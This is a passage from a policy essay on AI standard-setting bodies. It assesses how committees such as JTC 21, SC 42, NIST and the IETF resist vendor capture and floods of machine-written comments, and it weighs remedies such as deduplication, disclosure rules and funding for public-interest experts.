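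CEN and CENELEC published the quality management standard, EN 18286, in July 2026. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), CEN and CENELEC wrote that it "changes everything", though it covers only one of the AI Act standards' ten subjects. They described it as one of the first building blocks of a set that would also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

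### Capture, too few volunteers or a hard job?

Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large companies of delaying JTC 21 on purpose, to keep the work at ISO. Like the advertisers in W3C's Do Not Track group, the companies had a motive. Late standards led to calls for a later start to the Act, which would postpone the companies' obligations. But they also lose legal certainty while they wait. The best-documented fight was over the quality management standard, which was finished first, so that fight can't explain why the others took longer.

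The ordinary difficulty of writing these standards explains a good deal. Harmonised standards previously covered product safety, such as whether a toy catches fire, and the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. The problems Commission officials found in February 2025 are typical of a committee writing many connected texts at once. A shortage of drafters is also plausible, if only five people in a national committee do any writing.

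The results of the exceptional measures can help distinguish these explanations. If the small group finished its six drafts quickly and the working groups accepted them with minor changes, the main problem was probably a lack of people or coordination. If the working groups reopened the same arguments, the main problem was disagreement. Neither result would rule out capture, because a small group could also finish quickly by leaving out the other side's objections.

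Testing for capture would require the comments on each draft, the commenters' ultimate employers and the editors' decisions. Companies' comments may be accepted more often because they are better, so the most useful cases are those where a company and a public-interest group wanted opposite things. If the companies usually won those cases, and the Commission then found the text too weak for the Act, that would be good evidence of capture. CEN and CENELEC could publish how often comments were accepted, by type of employer, without naming any individual.

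Legal scholars Karen Yeung and Shaw don't think the Commission should wait for that evidence. They argue in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit themselves, and that the Commission should lead the work itself on politically contested digital products. The Act allows it to do so through documents called common specifications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any but would reconsider if JTC 21's standards proved inadequate.

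### What the standards mean for AI agents

None of the ten subjects is specific to AI agents. An agent that screens job applicants would still have to meet the requirements, because hiring is a high-risk use. The standards on logging and human oversight would matter a great deal to its provider. The landlord's agent that manages door locks would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 sets no limits on an agent's actions.

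A separate, voluntary code of practice covers the general-purpose models that power most agents. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in helping to draft it, and the Commission received 430 submissions. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, the model providers also had workshops with the people in charge of the drafting, without other stakeholders present.

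## How well would AI agent safety standards withstand a coordinated campaign?

Most bodies that write rules for AI agents could probably withstand a flood of machine-written comments, because the people who decide can judge comments by their arguments rather than their number. A few companies working patiently inside a committee would be harder to resist. They may only need to stall a safety requirement, since it constrains no one until it is published.

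### Seven tests

The disputes over encryption, document formats, mobile networks and electrical conduit suggest seven questions to ask about a venue:

- Cost of entry: how much time or money does it take to add one more participant with influence? Sweden's committee on Office Open XML asked only for a fee, while 3GPP makes members attend meetings before they can vote.
- Identity and affiliation: can others find out who a participant is and who pays for their time? IEEE had to force this information out of its 802.20 group.
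- Counting heads: do numbers decide the outcome, as they did in the vote on plastic conduit?
- Independent judge: does the person who settles a dispute have a stake in it, or a history with one side?
- Working systems: does anyone have to show that the text works before the body approves it?
- Appeal: can someone outside the committee examine the substance of a complaint within a reasonable time?
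- Exit: can the losers take their work to another body, as some of Motorola's participants did, or ignore the result?

In the tables below, "strong" means that a venue's arrangements would help it resist a campaign. High barriers to entry raise a venue's rating, even though they also keep out honest newcomers. All the ratings are the author's judgement.

| Venue | Cost of entry | Identity and affiliation | Counting heads |
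|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Weak: anyone can comment for free | Fair: companies sign their comments, but nobody has to prove who they are | Strong: staff decide, and commenters have no vote |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Fair: anyone can propose a project, but becoming a maintainer takes sustained work | Fair: member companies are public, but individual contributors' funding may not be | Strong: maintainers decide technical questions |
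| IETF | Weak: an email address is enough | Weak: participants state their own affiliation | Fair: nobody votes, but the TLS chairs cited "roughly 7/10" |
| W3C | Fair: community groups are open, but working groups require membership or an invitation | Strong: related members have to share a vote | Fair: working groups vote only to break a deadlock, but members can vote on appeals |
| SC 42 | Fair: persuading a country takes time, but joining its committee can be cheap | Weak: disclosure depends on each national body | Weak: countries vote, with fixed thresholds |
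| ETSI | Fair: organisations pay fees that depend on their size | Fair: members are organisations, but consultants' clients may be unknown | Fair: members agree on the text, then national bodies vote on European standards |
| JTC 21 | Fair: taking part costs time and money, but a large company can join several national committees | Weak: speakers give only their name and country | Weak: national bodies vote on drafts |

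| Venue | Independent judge | Working systems | Appeal | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Fair: staff don't sell agents, but the agency also promotes their adoption | Weak: advice can come out before anyone has tested it | Weak: critics can mostly only comment on the next draft | Strong: the advice is voluntary |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Weak: maintainers may work for companies with a stake | Strong: developers can run the protocols | Weak: the board doesn't control technical content | Strong: anyone can copy the open-source code and develop it separately |
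| IETF | Fair: chairs stand aside from their own drafts, but one director judged the same dispute twice | Fair: implementations expose faults, but the IETF doesn't always require them | Fair: there are several levels, but an answer can take months | Strong: developers can choose another protocol |
| W3C | Strong: Council members come mainly from two elected boards | Strong: groups have to show that the specification can be implemented | Strong: the Council publishes its reasons, and members can challenge them | Fair: browser makers can go their own way, but websites need them to agree |
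| SC 42 | Weak: national bodies answer for their own votes | Weak: a management standard has no products to connect | Weak: ISO and the IEC rejected the Office Open XML appeals on procedure | Fair: JTC 21 was able to write its own text |
| ETSI | Fair: national bodies check European standards that members wrote | Fair: testers can check some security requirements | Fair: opponents can take their case to the national bodies | Fair: buyers can ask for another security standard |
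| JTC 21 | Strong: the European Commission checks each standard against the AI Act | Weak: no simple test shows that human oversight is adequate | Fair: critics can complain to the Commission, but it doesn't rewrite the text | Weak: only listed standards bring the legal presumption |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because a single good defence can be enough. JTC 21 counts votes and conceals affiliations, but the Commission stopped it from relying on ISO/IEC 42001. SC 42 has no comparable outside check, so it looks like the easiest of the seven to pack. The Agentic AI Foundation is hard to flood, but a company could still capture a protocol by employing its maintainers. NIST's staff are independent of any one vendor, although NIST describes its initiative as fostering "industry-led" standards.

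### A vendor group tries to weaken human oversight

Suppose a draft standard requires a person to approve any action by a building's AI agent that affects more than one flat. Five vendors want to replace "shall" with "should", which would turn the requirement into a recommendation. They have a commercial interest in the change because they sell agents that work without supervision, but they also have a reasonable argument that a landlord who gets too many requests may approve them all without reading them.

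At SC 42, the vendors' employees could join the national committees of several countries and argue for the change there. If 30 participating countries then vote, with no abstentions and no votes from observers, eight can block the draft under ISO's limit on negative votes, so it needs 23 votes in favor to pass.

Eight countries can use that rule to stop a draft, whether they care about tenants and object to "should" or agree with the vendors and object to "shall". Winning over eight countries is hard, even for companies with offices in many of them. But a deadlock hurts the vendors much less than the tenants, because without a standard the vendors can go on selling their agents as they are.

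In a war of attrition, a side that loses nothing by waiting never has to concede. The countries on the other side may eventually accept "should" just to get something published. The campaign at SC 42 therefore either succeeds or stalls, and either result could suit the vendors.

Customers such as banks and large landlords could change that by refusing to buy agents until a standard exists. Vendors would then lose sales with each month of delay, which would give them a reason to compromise. The requirement that negative votes come with technical comments helps less, because the vendors do have a technical point to make.

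Suppose the same companies try this at JTC 21, where the draft covers human oversight of an agent that screens job applicants. They might get the wording past the national bodies. But the AI Act requires human oversight of such systems, so a standard that only recommends it would probably fail the Commission's review. The companies would then have a published standard without the legal presumption of conformity they wanted.

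A subtler change, such as requiring oversight "appropriate to the context", might get through. Commission officials would have to decide whether the wording was too vague, probably with several other late standards waiting. They complained about the level of detail in early drafts, so they know to look for vague wording. The vendors might also be content with the delay from a rejection. But once the high-risk rules apply, the legal duty exists with or without a standard, which makes stalling less attractive than it would be at SC 42.

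### Twenty thousand machine-written comments

Automated responses have already flooded one government consultation. In October 2023, the UK asked the public about plans to reduce smoking and youth vaping. The health department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) as coming from bots, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). Almost all of the responses classified as bots opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

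Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that 79.6% of the 27,921 responses the department accepted supported the restrictions. It excluded the rest, and the ban went ahead. If the department had counted every response, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions.

The responses were easy to catch because they were crude. They contained no written answers, and many were duplicates sent at high speed from a few internet addresses. The department said that fraudulent responses also didn't follow the route that real people took through the survey. Nobody has identified the sender, and the researchers couldn't check the classification because the department withheld the technical data. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) attributes the responses to AI, but the study doesn't establish what software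 produced them.

A large response isn't suspicious in itself. After 18,480 people answered an EU consultation on tobacco taxes, an opinion piece in The Critic argued that this was a small number for a tax that would affect tens of millions, and noted that 4.6 million people had answered an EU consultation on daylight saving time.

A campaign aimed at NIST would probably look different, because the agency's consultations invite written arguments. Suppose NIST proposes advising developers to have a person approve high-stakes actions, and it receives 20,000 differently worded comments opposing the idea. At five minutes each, reading them would take 1,667 hours, or about a year of one person's work. If the comments contain only 60 distinct arguments, staff could group them and spend two hours on each argument, for a total of 120 hours.

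NIST's staff decide what to publish, so the comments would fail if none of the 60 arguments was any good. If one was good, NIST should change the draft, regardless of who or what made the argument. The campaign could still succeed if the agency's leaders or members of Congress treated the number of comments as a measure of public opinion. It would also stall the work if staff tried to read every comment in order, and one from a tenants' association might sit unread for months. A large volume of comments could do more damage to a binding rule, because a US agency has to respond to significant comments when it makes such a rule.

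Governments have coped with this kind of pressure fairly well so far. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or credible outsiders blamed AI for a surge in requests or for longer ones. They judged the strain moderate and thought familiar measures would stop most floods. In consultations on Japan's energy plan and on German environmental assessments, for example, officials dismissed responses in batches, apparently successfully. The cases don't prove that AI caused the surges, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

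The senders might also target an IETF last call, perhaps on a protocol that lets an agent ask a person for approval. The closest precedent is the July 2026 dispute at AFRINIC, the African address registry, where participants complained of a flood of AI-written posts. The proposal concerned AS-SETs, the named lists of networks that operators use when filtering internet routes. It required each new list's name to begin with a network's number so that no two lists could share a name.

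On 21 July, one of the two chairs reminded the list that neither the number of opponents nor repetition influences the outcome. El-Nakhal (2026), in *PDWG Co-Chairs communication regarding observed behavior on AFPUB-2026-ASN-001-DRAFT02*, also complained that someone still had to read and assess every post. Three days later, a participant saw a "workable détente", with fewer AI-written posts and list members still willing to consider the arguments in them.

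In the end, 19 people raised objections in 101 posts, and people argued in another 63 messages about whether some of those posts were AI-generated or coordinated. AFRINIC's *Ratification Report for the Policy Proposal, Hierarchical Names for New AS-SETs* (2026) sorts the objections into 11 themes, lists who raised each one and gives the chairs' response. Fourteen people raised the most common theme, and six themes came from one person each. The chairs marked nine themes as addressed and the other two as raising nothing new. They recommended ratification, and the board agreed on 25 September (Bensley, *Require newly created AS-SETs to have hierarchical names*, 2026).

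This is how Resnick's version of rough consensus should work, and the chairs finished less than three weeks after the last call. They were less thorough with at least one objection, which they dismissed as a misunderstanding of what a database contains, without explaining the mistake.

The chairs also seem to have missed an objection. On 27 July, Sphilile (2026) pointed out that the staff's impact assessment listed RDAP, a system for looking up registration data, as affected by the change. Standard RDAP queries don't cover AS-SETs, so Sphilile asked how that would work. The chairs answered several of Sphilile's other points in their report, but not this one. It was probably minor and concerned the assessment more than the rule, but a serious new objection could be missed in the same way.

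A similar campaign at the IETF would probably delay the group by a few weeks without changing its decision. But the AFRINIC chairs had to deal with only 19 objectors, and nobody knows how a working group would cope with 1,900.

### Is safety harder to defend than interoperability?

When two lock makers disagree about a message format, they can connect their products and see whether the door opens. The result settles the disagreement, regardless of how many people support each side. No such test can show whether an agent should need approval to change the keys to two flats or only to twenty. The answer depends on how much risk people will accept, so a committee may be tempted to treat the number of supporters as evidence.

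Safety committees also have few independent experts and little time, as JTC 21's late drafts showed. This makes it hard for them to turn down a company that offers finished text.

People who write interoperability standards argue about risk too, so the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Standalone ML-KEM and the hybrid method both work, but the TLS group spent more than a year arguing over which dangers mattered. The group at least agreed on what the two methods do, while a committee on human oversight may not agree on what oversight means.

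One counterargument is that agencies and good chairs weigh reasons rather than count submissions. The vaping consultation and the AFRINIC case support this where the threat is a flood of submissions. But weighing reasons offers less protection when most of them come from one side. Most of the known respondents to NIST's request about agent security were companies and trade associations, so a conscientious official who read every word would still have heard mainly from them.

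People can also ignore a bad voluntary standard. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared downloads and development activity for competing agent protocols in November 2026 and found that the most heavily announced were often not the most widely used. The freedom to ignore a standard is good protection against an interoperability standard that doesn't work. But popularity can be a misleading sign of a good safety standard, because vendors may adopt a lax one for being cheap to follow. If courts then accept that standard as evidence of reasonable care, ignoring it won't help a tenant who gets locked out.

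The most persuasive reply is that measurements can replace some of the argument. If an agent's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 actions, a tester needs 0.999ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 actions takes about 300,000 trials. Princeton researchers wanted failure rates between these two for critical infrastructure.

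The trials have to resemble real use, and a committee still has to decide which failure rate is acceptable. But they make the disagreement much clearer. NIST, NSA and CISA, for example, set no time limit for stopping an agent. If a standard required an agent to stop within five seconds, anyone could time it. A vendor that wanted thirty seconds would have to request that and explain why, instead of quietly supporting vague wording.

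Safety requirements are therefore harder to defend, though this is partly because of how committees write them. A numerical requirement is easier to test and harder to weaken without anyone noticing. But some requirements, such as treating job applicants fairly, can't be reduced to one number, and a committee that keeps only measurable requirements may leave out the most important ones.

### Which remedies are worth their cost?

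Grouping duplicate comments has the best record for the effort it takes. It shortened the list of comments on Office Open XML and let AFRINIC's two chairs deal with 101 posts as 11 themes. But a new point can be lost if it is put in the wrong group. Chairs could reduce that risk by publishing the list of issues for a week before they decide, so that anyone can point out what is missing. Sphilile had asked for such a record and wanted the chairs to write it, since a supporter of the proposal shouldn't judge whether the objections to it have been answered.

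AI tools can do much of the sorting. In 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments had introduced AI in response, mostly for one limited step such as analysing the sentiment of comments on British planning documents. A standards body would do better to sort comments by argument than by sentiment, because one expert's objection may matter more than a thousand favourable comments.

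People would still have to check the sorting. Suppose a model groups 5,000 comments and a person reads 300 of them at random. If the model has misfiled 1% of the comments, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one mistake. But if only one comment contains a new objection and the model has misfiled it, there is a 6% chance that the sample includes it. Random checks can therefore reveal a bad tool, but they won't reliably catch a lone expert's misfiled comment, so the expert needs to see the published list and complain.

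Requiring participants to disclose their employer and funding also takes little effort, and the 802.20 case showed that a standards body can do it. In the British vaping consultation, 307 responses disclosed links with the tobacco industry, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. JTC 21 would benefit most from such a rule.

Disclosure rules don't cover people whom a company has persuaded but not paid. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reported that 26% of individual vapers' submissions to an Australian consultation on vaping contained text from an industry campaign's template. The study behind that figure concluded that the campaign had bypassed the rules on declaring conflicts of interest. Those vapers may well have meant what they sent, so the fair response is to answer the shared text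 once and read whatever they added.

Caps on the number of documents, like 3GPP's, would suit ETSI and W3C's working groups better than an open IETF list, but they don't make submissions shorter. Schmitz and colleagues found longer or more complex requests in 90% of their cases and more requests in 60%, so a limit on length may be at least as useful.

Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information tried something like that in April 2026, when the office stopped accepting appeals by email because of long AI-generated submissions. People now have to use a web form or the post. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) quotes officials who expected the form, which has a word limit, to make the actual complaint easier to find. One realised that people could still paste AI text into it, and others worried about applicants who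 have trouble with web forms.

Appeals to that office also cost €50. A fee like that would stop most people from sending a thousand comments, but it might also deter a tenants' association that wants to send only one. Schmitz and colleagues found that fees and similar obstacles are the quickest defence to set up but mostly deter poorer people and those less used to computers. A standards body that needs more public-interest participants should avoid such obstacles.

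Identity checks are more expensive and raise similar problems. Schmitz and colleagues recommend digital identity for the services most at risk, because it makes per-person limits enforceable. It would have made 90,835 fake responses much harder to send. But it wouldn't have affected the Australian template, because real people submitted it. It could also deter someone who wants to report a fault in their own employer's product. A message that Hameed quoted on a W3C list describes a milder version, in which newcomers post in separate threads until they have earned a reputation. Its writer acknowledged that this can silence a newcomer who has a legitimate point. Checking identity makes sense for people who vote or hold office, but people who only comment should need only a good argument.

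Moderators also need rules they can apply to both sides. At AFRINIC, Silber (2026) wanted clearer limits so that moderators would face fewer accusations of bias, and Oaiya (2026) wanted them to act against duplication and flooding, whatever tool the sender had used. On the North American registry's list, Fernando (2026) didn't object to AI-polished messages as long as a person reviewed and sent them. A limit on repeated posts is the easiest of these to enforce, because moderators can see repetition but can't tell whether a person reviewed a message.

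None of these measures would do much about the five vendors, who are identifiable and acting within their rights. Balance rules address them more directly, but a company with allies in several categories can still block a draft, and the rules can't fill seats that nobody can afford to take. There is also little evidence that such rules change outcomes.

Paying public-interest experts would help with that. EU grants to the four Annex III organisations average about €4.2 million a year in total, which covers all their standards work. Nobody has shown that this money changes the final texts, but unlike a fee or a cap, it gives committees more people to read the drafts. A grant tied to AI agents could pay for engineers who can design tests as well as attend meetings, so that at least one side in a dispute over oversight has measurements and no product to sell.
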